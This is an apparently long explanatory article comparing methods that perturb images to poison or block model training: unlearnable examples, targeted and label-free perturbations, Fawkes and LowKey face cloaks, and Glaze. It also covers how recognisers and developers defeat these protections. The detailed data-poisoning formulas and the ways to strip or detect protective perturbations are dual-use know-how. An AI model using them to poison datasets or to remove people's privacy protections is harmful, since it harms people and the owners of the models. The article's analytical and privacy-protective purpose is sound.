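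Error-maximising noise instead makes the surrogate misclassify the images. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021) explains the effect with the example of a dog picture to which the noise has added cat features. The picture is still labelled "dog", so a model trained on it learns to associate cat features with dogs. In tests, networks fitted the perturbed images almost perfectly but did as badly on the originals as on new images. The method is close to a collision, except that the owner changes the surrogate's prediction rather than its features.

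Both kinds of noise need labels, because the error measures how far the surrogate's output is from a label. With the right labels, they can work very well. *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (Zhu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports that a ResNet-18 trained on protected CIFAR-10 images reached 24% accuracy with error-minimising noise and 11% with error-maximising noise. The same network reached 94% when trained on clean images, and random guessing gives 10%.

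The effect is less reliable on larger images and other model architectures. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments with 100 ImageNet classes, a small vision transformer reached 17 to 31% accuracy when trained on protected images, depending on the method, compared with 38% when trained on clean images.

### Why a shared direction helps

Suppose an owner perturbs 100 images and each perturbation moves the image's features by 1 unit. If all of them move in the same direction, their mean moves by 1. If each moves in an independent random direction, most of the movement cancels and the mean typically moves by 1/√100, or 0.1. A model trained on these images under one name or caption learns mainly what they have in common, so it is more likely to associate a shared movement with that name or caption.

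Real perturbations are not independent, because the owner computes them on the same extractor and the images often resemble one another. If ρ is the average cosine similarity between the movements of two images, the typical shift of the mean for n images is:

√(1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ)

With 100 images and ρ = 0.25, this comes to 0.51. Even modest agreement gives about half the effect of a common target, so 0.1 is a worst case for methods without one.

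The linear feature from the earlier sections shows where the disagreement comes from. A perturbation of 8/255 can raise or lower it by up to 0.96. A collision with a target whose feature is higher raises it for every image. A push maximises the squared change (w·δ)², where w is the list of weights, and its gradient is:

2(w·δ)w

This is zero when δ is zero, because the unperturbed image has the smallest possible distance from itself. A search that starts there never moves, so the owner has to start from a small random perturbation. Every later step then moves the feature further in whichever direction the random start moved it. About half of the images end up at +0.96 and half at −0.96, and the mean of 100 images typically moves by about 0.1. In a deep network, one direction often takes the features further than its opposite, so the features of different images are likely to move in the same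 direction more often than in this example.

Moving all the classes in a dataset in the same direction keeps their positions relative to one another, so a classifier still has to use the content of the pictures to tell them apart. To mislead a classifier trained only on protected images, an owner should move images similarly within each class and differently between classes. A single target works better when all the perturbed images represent one thing, such as one artist's style.

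### A test on image generators

In *Targeted Attack Improves Protection against Unauthorized Diffusion Customization*, Zheng, Liang and Wu (2023) tested whether a shared target helps protect images from Stable Diffusion 1.5. This generator learns to predict how to remove noise from an image's latent representation, a compressed form of the image. Untargeted protections make these predictions wrong in any direction. The paper's method, ACE, instead moves the predictions for every protected image toward one fixed pattern, the encoding of a high-contrast, repetitive texture. A variant called ACE+ adds an ordinary collision, which moves the image's own latent representation toward the same pattern.

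They adapted the generator to 20 protected images at a time with LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights. They capped the perturbations at 4/255 and scored 100 generated images with an automatic quality measure. Higher scores here mean more damage. The strongest untargeted competitor was ASPL, from the tool Anti-DreamBooth.

| Protection | Damage to generated faces | Damage to generated paintings | Outputs without a detectable face |
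|---|---|---|---|
| none | 20.7 | 22.9 | 2% |
| ASPL (untargeted) | 33.6 | 46.7 | 33% |
| ACE | 31.5 | 40.5 | 100% |
| ACE+ | 35.7 | 48.5 | 7% |
| ACE with a second texture | 32.8 | 76.5 | 75% |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that targeted protection is clearly better, but their table supports a weaker conclusion. On the quality measure, basic ACE did less damage than ASPL to both faces and paintings. ACE and ACE+ share a target, yet one made every face undetectable and the other hardly any. Changing the target texture nearly doubled the damage to paintings, so the choice of target may matter more than having one. An earlier targeted version of ASPL had not beaten the untargeted one. In a survey of 1,304 artists, ACE gave the worse output in 55% of the comparisons with ASPL, a small lead for ACE.

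Zheng and colleagues hypothesize that the benefit arises because the generator learns to cancel the errors that the perturbations cause. If the errors follow the same pattern in every image, one correction cancels them all, and the generator then applies it to every image it generates. In an example with ACE, the error and the learned correction had a cosine similarity of −0.30, so they pointed in partly opposite directions. This fits the hypothesis but doesn't prove it.

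### Targets that need no labels

An owner can use a texture as the target without knowing what the protected image shows, since almost no artwork looks like a dense black and white pattern. Texture targets, often called anchors, are therefore a counterexample to Zhang and colleagues' claim that a collision requires knowing the image's category. Mist, an earlier tool by two of the researchers behind ACE, uses a texture they chose by hand.

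Mo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *QRShield*, compute the texture instead. They removed different frequency bands from the latent representations of artworks and found that the generator's predictions depended most on fine detail. They also found that repeating patterns disrupted the generator more. Their anchor is a small block of values, each −1 or +1, which they repeat across the latent representation and optimise for fine detail.

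The representation has four channels, and when Mo and colleagues moved one of them toward an anchor, most of the others moved toward it too. They therefore use the same anchor for all four, which brings the artwork closer to it within the same budget. The final step, an ordinary collision, minimises the squared distance between the artwork's latent representation and the anchor. They report that QRShield is three times as fast as earlier protection methods and uses nearly half as much memory.

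PhotoGuard, introduced by Salman and colleagues in 2023, protects a single picture from being edited with a generator. Its encoder attack moves the picture's latent representation toward that of a fixed image, such as a plain grey one, so that the generator has no usable version of the original to edit. The owner doesn't need labels or any knowledge of the picture's category. The argument about a shared direction doesn't apply, because the generator isn't training on a set of protected pictures. The target only affects what the failed edit is likely to look like.

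#### Wrong clusters instead of wrong classes

*Unlearnable Clusters* (2023) shows how an owner can get a different target for each group of images without any labels. The method has three steps:

1. Compute the features of all the images with a surrogate, and divide the images into ten clusters with K-means, a standard algorithm that groups nearby points.
2. Assign each cluster the centre of the next cluster as its target, and the last cluster the centre of the first.
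3. For each cluster, train a small network to produce one perturbation that moves all of the cluster's images toward the wrong centre.

This method minimises a distance between features and a target, which is how Zhang and colleagues define a collision, although they classify the method as error-minimising noise.

Error-based noise depends on the owner's labels, but a scraper may label the same picture differently, for example as "animal" instead of "cat". Unlearnable Clusters addresses this problem. To test it, the researchers made perturbations with five earlier methods, using labels predicted by a surrogate trained on ImageNet, then trained a ResNet-18 on the true labels. On Pets, a dataset of 37 breeds of cats and dogs, the network reached 62% accuracy with clean images, 51 to 55% with the earlier methods, and 12% with Unlearnable Clusters. Accuracy was 5% when Unlearnable Clusters used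 CLIP, an encoder trained on captioned images, as the surrogate. Accuracy also stayed close to random guessing when the researchers merged the breeds into as few as five classes.

These results required a cap of 16/255, twice the usual one, and they vary between datasets. On 100 ImageNet classes, the CLIP version reduced accuracy from 78% to 40%, so the network still learned a great deal. On Microsoft Azure, a commercial platform, the best version reduced accuracy on a car dataset from 48% to 22%.

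Using one perturbation for a whole cluster moves the images' features consistently, but it also makes the protection easier to remove. Someone who has the clean original of one image can subtract it from the protected version to recover most of the perturbation, then remove that from the rest of the cluster. Recompression or resizing would make this less exact.

### Labels without a target

In *Is Adversarial Training Really a Silver Bullet for Mitigating Data Poisoning?*, Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2023) present Entangled Features (EntF), a method designed to withstand adversarial training. They first train a reference model and compute the average features of each class, its centroid. The "push" version moves each image away from the centroid of its own class, while the "pull" version moves it toward the centroid of another class. Zhang and colleagues therefore classify push as dissimilarization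 and pull as collision.

EntF-push has no target, but it still needs labels to compute the class centroids. It differs slightly from dissimilarization because it measures distance from the class centroid rather than from the image's own features. Its search therefore doesn't need a random start, since an image almost never lies exactly at its class centroid and the gradient at the image is generally not zero.

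Researchers had generally assumed that adversarial training removes the effect of perturbations whose budget is no larger than its own. With both budgets at 8/255, Wen and colleagues used EntF to reduce the accuracy of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model by 13.3 points. They calculate that discarding 83% of the training data would have had the same effect. Zhu, Miao and colleagues later measured a smaller drop of 9.4 points, from 85.1% with clean data to 75.7% with EntF.

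EntF hardly affects ordinary training. In the same tests, a ResNet-18 trained normally on EntF images reached 92.0% accuracy, compared with 94.5% when trained on clean ones. A developer who collects EntF images can therefore skip adversarial training and get a more accurate model than adversarial training would produce even on clean data. Wen and colleagues suggest combining EntF with another kind of perturbation to affect both types of training.

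#### MI-UE

MI-UE, the method Zhu, Miao and colleagues propose, fits Zhang and colleagues' taxonomy least well. The taxonomy lists it under collision, but it has no target image, class or style. It uses labels to find images of the same class and perturbs them so that their features point in similar directions, while moving the features of different classes apart. It also retrains the surrogate on the perturbed images during this process. The features of each class end up close to a common point that the owner did not choose.

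The name refers to mutual information, a measure of how much can be learned about the perturbed images' features from those of the clean images. Zhu, Miao and colleagues found that perturbations that lowered mutual information more also tended to reduce accuracy more, with a rank correlation of 0.78 across the methods they compared. They also derived an upper limit on mutual information that falls as the features within a class become less varied, which is why they draw these features together. The derivation only partly justifies this, because it treats as constant a term that depends on how the owner makes the perturbations.

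The experimental results are stronger. A ResNet-18 trained on MI-UE images reached 9.95% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 94.45% when trained on clean images. A larger vision transformer, ViT-B, reached 15.5%, compared with 90.9%. Halving the cap to 4/255 left the ResNet-18's accuracy at 10.5%. When the researchers removed the part of the objective that aligns feature directions, accuracy rose to 51.7%, so much of the effect depends on that alignment.

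MI-UE also lowered the model's accuracy more than EntF did at every strength of adversarial training in these tests. At 8/255, the model reached 70.6% accuracy with MI-UE and 75.7% with EntF. At 6/255, it reached 45.6% with MI-UE and 76.8% with EntF.

#### Deep Hiding

In *Semantic Deep Hiding for Robust Unlearnable Examples*, Meng, Yi and colleagues (2024) hide a second picture in each protected image. An image generator supplies the hidden pictures, and a network trained to hide images inside others embeds them. In the class-wise version, every image in a class contains the same hidden picture, so all the photographs of snakes might contain an invisible desk. In the sample-wise version, the hidden pictures have the same outline but different textures.

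Zhang and colleagues classify Deep Hiding as dissimilarization, but its objective has no term that pushes an image away from its original features. One term instead makes the perturbations within a class resemble one another in feature space. Both this term and the choice of hidden pictures require labels, so *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is correct to list the method as needing them.

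A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 reached 10.1% accuracy with the class-wise version and 12.9% with the sample-wise version, compared with 94.6% with clean images. The sample-wise version is harder to discover but less dependable. A vision transformer reached 65.7% accuracy when trained on the sample-wise version, but only 10.0% when trained on the class-wise version.

#### How much of the effect survives

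Strong JPEG compression removes most of the protection these methods give. At quality 10, Meng and colleagues measured 84% accuracy for class-wise Deep Hiding, compared with 85% for clean images compressed the same way. Quality 10 visibly damages a picture, but at quality 50 accuracy was still 79%, compared with 91% for clean images. Zhu, Miao and colleagues report 81% accuracy for MI-UE under a compression-based defence.

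Training without labels also gets around a pattern that works by standing in for a label. Meng and colleagues tested SimCLR, which learns features by matching different crops of the same picture. Accuracy was 71% with class-wise Deep Hiding and 74% with clean images, and none of the eight other protections they tested lowered it much either. *Unlearnable Clusters*, however, reports some effect on SimCLR with the Pets images. Large encoders often learn from captions or from images alone, so results from labelled CIFAR-10 training are weak evidence of protection against them.

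### A push without labels

The method closest to the dissimilarization formula is 14A, which Chen, Zhang and others presented in 2024. According to Zhang and colleagues, it trains a generator to perturb images so that their features move as far as possible from the originals in concept, while the images still look natural. Li, Chen and colleagues also list it as needing no labels, which makes it an example of the label-free option that Zhang and colleagues describe. Neither survey compares its effect with that of a targeted method under the same conditions.

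Such a comparison would most directly test the argument for using a target. One generator makes all the perturbations, so they may be more alike than if each image were pushed separately, which could compensate for the missing target. The better-documented methods all make the changes consistent across images in some way. Texture anchors use a common target, Unlearnable Clusters uses one perturbation per cluster, and MI-UE and Deep Hiding use labels.

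### What each method requires

The table below lists these requirements separately. "Labels" means class labels for the protected images. The share of images is the one used in the main tests or assumed in the method's definition. This share is not always the minimum.

| Method | Target | Labels | Surrogate | Images to perturb | Effect sought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-label poisoning by collision | one image | yes | yes | a small part of the training set | one chosen wrong answer |
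| Fawkes, Glaze | another person or style | only the owner's identity or style | yes | the owner's images | the model learns the wrong face or style |
| PhotoGuard's encoder attack | a fixed image | no | yes | one picture | edits of the picture fail |
| Texture anchors (Mist, ACE, QRShield) | a fixed texture | no | yes | all images used to adapt the generator | spoiled pictures |
| Unlearnable Clusters | the centre of a wrong cluster | no | yes | every image of a protected class | low accuracy under any labels |
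| EntF-pull | the centroid of another class | yes | yes | the whole training set | low accuracy after adversarial training |
| EntF-push | none | yes | yes | the whole training set | low accuracy after adversarial training |
| 14A | none | no | yes | the whole training set | low accuracy |
| Deep Hiding | a hidden picture for each class | yes | yes | the whole training set | low accuracy |
| MI-UE | none | yes | yes | the whole training set | low accuracy |
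| Error-based noise | none, or a wrong class | yes | yes | the whole training set | low accuracy |

Zhang and colleagues' claim holds for clean-label poisoning, where the attacker must know the base image's label to get the intended wrong answer. It is wrong for textures and clusters, and it holds only weakly for Fawkes and Glaze. Fawkes chooses a person whose extracted features differ from the user's, and Glaze chooses a style unlike the artist's own, but users already know whose face or art they are protecting.

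The share of images that are protected matters because a model can learn a class from whatever clean pictures of it remain. *Unlearnable Clusters* tested mixtures in which each breed of pet was either fully protected or clean. The model learned the clean breeds normally but gained almost nothing from the protected ones. The test doesn't show what happens when a scraper finds both protected and clean photographs of the same breed.

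### Which method suits which owner

Artists and private individuals usually publish a few pictures at a time and can't perturb anyone else's. A fixed target suits them best because pictures they protect years apart still move in the same direction, as long as they keep the same target and extractor. MI-UE and Unlearnable Clusters lack this advantage because they compute perturbations for a whole collection together. A texture anchor may suit an artist who wants a generator to produce obviously ruined pictures, while Glaze aims for clean pictures in the wrong style. Someone who only wants to stop edits of one photograph needs protection like PhotoGuard's, which doesn't depend on training.

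By contrast, a platform that hosts unsorted uploads from many users controls a large share of the images a scraper might take from it, but it has no reliable labels and can't predict the scraper's. Unlearnable Clusters fits this case, preferably with a strong general encoder such as CLIP as the surrogate. The platform would have to accept perturbations of up to 16/255 and should expect partial protection on a varied collection, as in the ImageNet test. Perturbing each image separately would leave no shared perturbation for a scraper to subtract, but the researchers tested only shared perturbations.

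An organisation that publishes a complete labelled dataset can use MI-UE. It gave the lowest accuracy in most of Zhu, Miao and colleagues' comparisons, and perturbing CIFAR-10 took them about 3.6 hours. Deep Hiding is an alternative if simple image filters are the main concern, since its class-wise version kept accuracy at about 16% or less under mean, median and Gaussian filters. Neither method is reliable against a developer who compresses the images or trains without labels. EntF is hard to recommend on its own, because it barely affects ordinary training and MI-UE did better against adversarial training.

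A photographer with a few hundred dog pictures owns only a small part of a common class, so an unlearnable perturbation can at best make those pictures useless to the developer. The model will still learn about dogs from other people's photographs. Damaging what it learns about dogs in general requires a poisoning attack such as Nightshade, which uses a chosen target concept so that many poisoned images push the model in the same direction.

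## Cloaking faces against recognition systems

Anyone who posts photographs under their own name gives face recognition companies labelled examples of their face. Fawkes, a tool Shan and colleagues released in 2020, is meant to make these examples misleading by cloaking the photographs before the user posts them. It worked almost perfectly in its developers' tests. Later tests showed that the protection often fails on recognisers the tool wasn't designed for, and that companies can remove it from photographs they have already collected.

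### How Fawkes makes a cloak

Fawkes works in three steps:

1. Choose a target person. The program draws K people at random from a public face dataset and averages the features of each person's photographs to get a centroid, C_k. It picks the person T = argmax_k min_x Dist(Φ(x), C_k), where x ranges over the user's photographs.
2. Cloak each photograph. The program pairs it with a random photograph of the target and searches for a small change that brings their features together. The budget is 0.007 on DSSIM, a perceptual measure of image difference.
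3. Publish only cloaked photographs. The user also has to remove name tags from clean photographs that friends have posted.

The formula in step 1 scores each candidate by its distance from the closest of the user's photographs. Suppose one candidate is at distances 9, 9 and 3 from three photographs, and another is at 6, 7 and 6. Fawkes picks the second, although the first is farther away on average, because a cloak toward the first would hardly move the third photograph's features.

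Shan and colleagues ultimately aim to move an image's features as far as possible from the originals. They use a target because it speeds up the search and keeps the features from becoming so extreme that a company could easily spot them.

A cloak works only if somebody else in the recogniser's database is closer, in features, to the user's real face than the cloaked photographs are. For example, if features were points on a line, the user's clean photographs might be at 0, the cloaked ones at 10 and another person's at 4. A recogniser that has only the cloaked photographs under the user's name would match a new, clean picture at 0 to the other person, who is closer. If the only other person were at 15, it would still name the user. In Shan and colleagues' tests, protection was 68% when the model could identify two people and over 99% when it could identify more than six.

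### Results from the Fawkes developers

Shan and colleagues trained four extractors, using two network designs and two face datasets. To imitate a company's recogniser, they added a new final layer to an extractor and trained that layer on photographs of public figures, with one person's photographs cloaked. They measured protection as the share of that person's uncloaked test photographs that the model assigned to someone else.

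Protection was 100% when the user and the company used the same extractor. Ordinary cloaks moved the features much less when the company used a different one. Shan and colleagues therefore computed the cloaks on adversarially trained extractors, which respond less to small pixel patterns. These "robust" cloaks gave 95 to 100% protection in every combination of extractors, and 100% when the company trained its model from scratch.

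They also tested three commercial services with photographs of one of the paper's authors, uploading 50 for the service to learn from and testing it on 32 others:

| Service | Protection without a cloak | Ordinary cloak | Robust cloak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure Face | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Amazon Rekognition | 0% | 34% | 100% |
| Face++ | 0% | 0% | 100% |

This evidence is weak because 32 pictures of one person can't show how protection varies between people. Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues (2021), who introduce a competing tool in *LowKey*, also object that the database contained only 50 images. They point out that police often look through a list of 50 candidates, so keeping a person out of first place may not be enough.

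### How clean photographs undo the protection

Protection fell below 39% once more than 15% of the user's photographs in the training set were uncloaked, because the model then learned to associate the user's name with some of their real features as well as the false ones.

As a remedy, Shan and colleagues propose a second account under another name. The user fills it with pictures of someone else, or of a computer-generated face, and perturbs them toward the user's own features. The model then associates that region of feature space with two names and is more likely to misidentify the user. Protection stayed above 87% when the user knew the company's feature extractor and less than 31% of the user's photographs were clean. When the user had to prepare for four possible extractors, protection averaged at least 65%.

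Clean photographs weaken the protection more when the recogniser matches a new picture to the nearest stored photograph. In the example on the line, one clean photograph at 1 is the closest to the new picture, however many cloaked ones are at 10. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, tested recognisers of this kind and found that a single clean photograph was enough to break the protection.

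### Training on cloaks, or waiting for a better extractor

Their main criticism applies even to users who never post a clean photograph. They tested Fawkes and LowKey on photographs of 530 celebrities. In each trial, one celebrity cloaked all the photographs available to the company, and the recogniser then tried to identify that person in clean ones. Averaged over 20 celebrities, a recogniser using WebFace, an ordinary extractor, misidentified cloaked users in 55 to 77% of pictures, depending on the tool, and everyone else in 8%.

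A company can remove this advantage by using the cloaking tools itself. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues cloaked photographs of half of the celebrities and fine-tuned the extractor to recognise each person in both the clean and the cloaked versions. The error rate for cloaked users then dropped to that of ordinary users, which ICLR Blogposts' *Data Poisoning is Hitting a Wall* gives as 5 to 8%. This is easier than ordinary adversarial training because a published cloak can't keep adapting to the model as the perturbations do there.

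The same access lets a company detect cloaks. A classifier trained on clean and cloaked photographs of 25 people detected 99.8% of the cloaked photographs of 20 others, and 99.8% of the photographs it flagged were cloaked. The company could discard the flagged photographs and keep any clean ones. Detection might also draw police attention to people who try to hide.

A company that knows nothing about cloaks may still defeat them by waiting for a better extractor. The original Fawkes substantially raised the error rate only on WebFace, the extractor it targeted. Version 1.0, released in April 2021, switched to newer ArcFace models and chose among them at random, according to Softpedia's *What's new in Fawkes 1.0* (2023). Version 1.0 caused a 100% error rate on the extractor it targeted and also worked on several established ones, but it failed on MagFace and on a version of CLIP that Radiya-Dixit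 and colleagues fine-tuned on faces. LowKey worked on MagFace but also failed on the fine-tuned CLIP.

These face tests are weaker evidence than they seem that waiting for newer models defeats cloaks. MagFace appeared in March 2021 and CLIP in January 2021, so both were public before Fawkes 1.0. The results show that cloaks can fail on unfamiliar extractors, even ones older than the cloak. In a more direct test of the effect of time, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues used four image classifiers that were among the best in 2015 to compute perturbations for ordinary photographs. The perturbations fooled other models of that period but had almost no effect on much later ones.

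Companies might hesitate to adopt a robust extractor if it were less accurate on people who don't cloak their pictures. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues avoided this loss of accuracy by running the most accurate model, MagFace, first and using the robust one only when MagFace's prediction had low confidence. Fewer than 2% of clean pictures needed both models, and overall accuracy was at least as high as with MagFace alone.

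### Why timing favours the recogniser

Users have to choose a cloak before they publish a photo, and they can't change the copy that a company downloads. The company chooses its model afterwards and can replace it at any time. A cloak therefore has to defeat every model the company may use for as long as the person's face stays recognisable, while the company needs only one model that resists the cloak. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues note that a recogniser trained on photos of someone at 20 can still identify them at 30.

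Better cloaks on later photographs don't restore the protection. When a user had cloaked half of their photographs with the original Fawkes and half with version 1.0, the recogniser's error rate was only 6%, even on the extractor that version 1.0 targets. The recogniser could match new pictures to the older, weakly cloaked half. A company could also ignore everything posted after it found a working defence, or use only photographs from before 2020, when few people could cloak them.

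When Shan and colleagues gave the company a much more robust feature extractor than the user's, protection fell to 64%. A more visible cloak restored it to 100%, but users would have to know before posting that they needed one. Cloaking tools could also give each user a secret random element, so that training a recognition system on one person's cloaks wouldn't help it against another's. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues consider this an open problem, and it would still not stop a company that waits for a better extractor.

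Someone who wears specially patterned glasses or make-up in front of a camera can adapt to a recogniser that is already in use, so the timing argument doesn't apply to them.

Fawkes also stopped working against Azure within months of its release. In January 2021, Janssen and Carton (2021) found that none of the tool's protection levels worked against Azure's new model. NDTV quoted Emily Wenger, one of the Fawkes developers, as saying that the service had suddenly become robust to cloaked images. The developers could update the program, but they could not change the photographs its users had already posted.

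### The Fawkes team's response

Shan and colleagues wrote in 2020 that they did not believe Fawkes was future-proof, and called it a first step. Wenger, Shan and colleagues largely accepted the criticism in their fullest later response, the 2021 survey *SoK: Anti-Facial Recognition Technology*. They concluded that no existing tool gives strong protection against recognisers that keep improving, and that a company that keeps adapting may eventually defeat tools like Fawkes.

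Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that only legislation can help, but Wenger and colleagues still see promise in cloaking if online platforms apply it to everyone's photographs, including those that friends post, and combine it with stricter limits on scraping. They also suggest that a growing number of cloaked photographs could gradually hide a person's real features, and that groups of users could protect one another. In FoggySight, for example, other people perturb their own photographs to crowd the user's real photographs out of the list of matches.

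Platform-wide cloaking would deal with stray clean photographs, but a company could still keep the cloaked photographs and train on the platform's cloaks later. Diluting clean photographs with cloaked ones also does little against a nearest-photograph search, which needs only one good match.

### LowKey and the question of a target

LowKey makes a photograph's features as different as possible from the original's without choosing another person to imitate. It maximises:

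(1/2n) Σᵢ (‖fᵢ(A(x)) − fᵢ(A(x′))‖² + ‖fᵢ(A(x)) − fᵢ(A(G(x′)))‖²) − α LPIPS(x, x′)

Here x is the original, x′ the cloaked version and fᵢ one of n = 4 extractors. A finds the face, crops it and aligns it to a standard position, as real recognisers do. G blurs the image, which makes the cloak rely on smoother patterns, and LPIPS penalises visible change. The blurred copy is already some distance from the original, so the search has a direction from the start without a random first perturbation.

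Cherepanova and colleagues compared the two tools on 100 people from the same celebrity dataset, with Fawkes at its highest setting. For Amazon, they added a million photographs of strangers. The figures are the share of clean pictures that the system still recognised, so lower is better for the user:

| System | No cloak | Fawkes | LowKey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, first match | 93.7% | 77.5% | 0.6% |
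| Amazon, first 50 matches | 95.4% | 94.9% | 2.4% |
| Azure, first match | 90.5% | 74.2% | 0.1% |
| Eight extractors they trained, first 50 matches | about 97% | about 97% | 0.6 to 5.5% |

This is strong evidence that LowKey was the better tool in early 2021. It doesn't show that having no target is better, because LowKey also uses four extractors at once, computes the cloak through the alignment step and limits visible change differently. In the last row, all eight extractors learned from the same face dataset, and LowKey uses four of them to compute its cloaks.

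Some of these differences have large effects. When Cherepanova and colleagues computed LowKey cloaks on a single extractor, the other extractors still recognised up to 53% of pictures. Alignment can have an even larger effect, as shown by a 2026 re-evaluation described below.

The results show that a face cloak can work without a target. Moving all of a user's photographs in the same direction helps when a model learns from the average of many photographs. A nearest-photograph search compares pictures one at a time, so each cloaked photograph only has to be far from the user's real face, in any direction. A fair test of whether the target helps would give the targeted and untargeted methods the same extractors, alignment and budget, and run each against both kinds of recogniser.

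### Tests on newer recognisers

The most informative recent test is by Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026), in *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*. They studied perturbations meant to stop a photograph's features from matching those of the person's clean photographs. Fawkes and LowKey have the same aim, but they did not test either. They surveyed 13 methods and, as far as they could establish, none of those published after 2021 aligned the face in its evaluation. Most resized the whole photograph or cropped it to a box around the face, while real systems also align the face to a template.

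They took the same protected photographs and compared the two procedures on three modern recognisers that had played no part in making the perturbations. Protection here means that the similarity between the protected photograph and the clean original fell below the recogniser's threshold for a match:

| Perturbation | Protection, whole photograph | Protection, aligned face |
|---|---|---|
| standard attack | 40.9% | 1.9% |
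| standard attack, computed through alignment | 56.8% | 47.3% |
| attack that concentrates changes where they matter most | 75.5% | 35.1% |
| the same, computed through alignment | 93.0% | 83.9% |

Cropping the background accounts for little of the loss. The aligned crop enlarges the face by about 1.28 times compared with the whole-photograph version, so the recogniser samples the perturbation at different points from those the attacker planned for. Shifting those points by half a pixel reduced the standard attack's protection by up to 55.5 percentage points on one older recogniser. On the four older recognisers in the study, computing the perturbation through alignment raised the standard attack's protection on aligned faces from 24% to 75%. LowKey already did this in 2021, which may explain part of its lead over Fawkes.

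The 84% in the last row also suggests that cloaks do not always stop working over time. Parlayıcı and colleagues computed these perturbations on recognisers from 2016 to 2019, and they still worked on most photographs with newer ones. A company therefore cannot be sure that waiting a few years for newer recognisers will help. However, the researchers tested an attack of their own, which changes some pixels by up to about 26 steps out of 255, and the recognisers had not been trained on it.

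The whole-photograph test also overstated protection against commercial services. It predicted that the standard attack would protect 72% of photographs on Face++, but the attack protected 13%, as the aligned test had predicted. On Amazon Rekognition, the attack protected 8%. Computing the perturbations through alignment raised protection on Face++ by 27 percentage points for one attack and 43 for the other.

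Recent evidence on Fawkes is sparse. In *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models* (2026), researchers cloaked a face dataset at Fawkes's middle setting, extracted the features and generated new faces from them. Another recogniser, MobileFace, still accepted many of these faces as the original people, so the cloaks had left much of each person's identity in the features rather than replacing it with someone else's. *AuraMask* (2026), which presents visible decorative filters as an alternative, compares them with Fawkes and LowKey, but the recognisers it names (ArcFace, VGGFace2 and FaceNet) date from 2018 or earlier.

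Neither Fawkes nor LowKey dependably protects against a current recogniser. Newer perturbations can still defeat some models that have not trained on them, but no published result shows a cloak that keeps working after a company adapts to it.

### When a cloak could still help

A cloak is most likely to work when the company has no clean, labelled photographs of the person. Most adults who have been online for years don't meet this condition, but a child could, as could someone who posts only under a pseudonym and has never attached a clean photograph to it. The company must also be unable to get clean photographs from an employer, a newspaper or a government database.

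A cloak's success also depends on who runs the recognition system. A small company or a stalker using a free, older extractor may never train against cloaks or recheck old photographs, while a large recognition company can do both. Even against a careless operator, a cloak is more likely to work if it is computed with several extractors and accounts for face alignment, and if the search covers many people, so that someone else is a closer match. If a person reviews the first 50 candidates, the cloak protects the user only if they are not among them.

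Cloaking suits short-term needs better than permanent ones. Someone who wants to avoid being identified at an event next week only needs the cloak to work on the models in use that week, though the company may still identify them later from stored pictures. Users who would have posted their photographs anyway lose little by cloaking them, apart from some image quality and the risk of detection. But users who post photographs only because they trust the cloak end up with less privacy than if they had never used it.

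## Protecting artworks from text-to-image models

In 2022, artists asked the makers of Fawkes whether it could stop image generators from copying their styles. It couldn't, according to Scientific American's *Artists Are Slipping Anti-AI ‘Poison’ into Their Art. Here’s How It Works*, so the team built Glaze to protect individual artists' styles and later Nightshade to damage what general models learn.

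### How a few artworks teach a generator a style

Stable Diffusion and most similar generators are latent diffusion models. An encoder compresses each training image into a latent representation. For a 512 by 512 pixel image, Stable Diffusion's encoder reduces 786,432 pixel values to 16,384 numbers. During training, the model adds noise to these numbers and learns to remove it using the image's caption. To generate a new image, the model starts with pure noise and removes it step by step, guided by the prompt. A decoder then converts the result to pixels. Glaze and Nightshade both create feature collisions in the encoder's output.

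Text-to-image models can easily copy some artists without further training. A prompt that names Greg Rutkowski produces pictures in his style because the training data includes many of his works under his name. To copy a less famous artist, a mimic fine-tunes the model on the artist's work. Shan and colleagues report that about 20 artworks and less than 20 minutes on a cheap graphics card are enough. The model can already draw people, landscapes and brushstrokes, so fine-tuning mostly has to link the artist's name to the right region of feature space.

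### How Glaze makes a style cloak

Glaze works in three steps:

1. Choose a target style. The program computes the average features of a few pictures in each of many public styles, and of the artist's own work. It ranks the styles by their distance from the artist's and picks one at random between the 50th and 75th percentiles. With the 1,119 candidates in the original tests, this leaves about 280 styles to pick from.
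2. Restyle each artwork. An image generator redraws it in the target style while keeping the subject and composition.
3. Perturb the original artwork until its features are close to those of the restyled copy.

For an artwork x and a target style T, the third step minimises:

‖Φ(x + δ) − Φ(Ω(x, T))‖² + α · max(LPIPS(δ) − p, 0)

Ω(x, T) is the restyled copy, and LPIPS is the perceptual measure that LowKey also uses. The second term is zero while the visible change stays within the budget p, so Glaze can use the whole budget without a penalty. The pixel term in the 2018 poisoning attack, by contrast, penalises every change. Glaze took an average of 1.2 minutes per artwork on a graphics card and 7.3 minutes on an ordinary processor.

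The target style has to be some distance from the artist's own because a style too close to it might make no visible difference. Fauvism and Impressionism, for example, can look alike to an untrained eye. Artists get the most protection if they use the same target for all their work.

### Why the target is a restyled copy

A face recogniser's features mainly describe what distinguishes one person from another, while a generator's encoder must keep enough information to rebuild the whole picture, including the objects, their positions and their colours. The same perturbation budget therefore moves the encoder's features less, and much of that movement may be unrelated to style. When Shan and colleagues tried Fawkes and LowKey on artworks, both did poorly at preventing mimicry, even with highly visible perturbations.

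A restyled copy of the artwork is a better target than an unrelated picture because more of the allowed movement changes the style. Suppose an unrelated picture differs from the artwork by 8 units in content and 6 in style, at right angles to each other, so that the total distance is 10. If the budget allows a movement of 2 units straight toward that picture, the style changes by 2 × 6/10 = 1.2 units and the content by 2 × 8/10 = 1.6. If the target is instead a restyled copy that differs only by the 6 units of style, the same movement changes the style by 2 units.

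The separation is only approximate, because a generator that restyles a picture can also alter its details. But it lets Glaze work without a mathematical definition of style, which Shan and colleagues consider impractical. Impressionism probably depends more on colour and Cubism more on shape, and the same style can look different from one artwork to the next.

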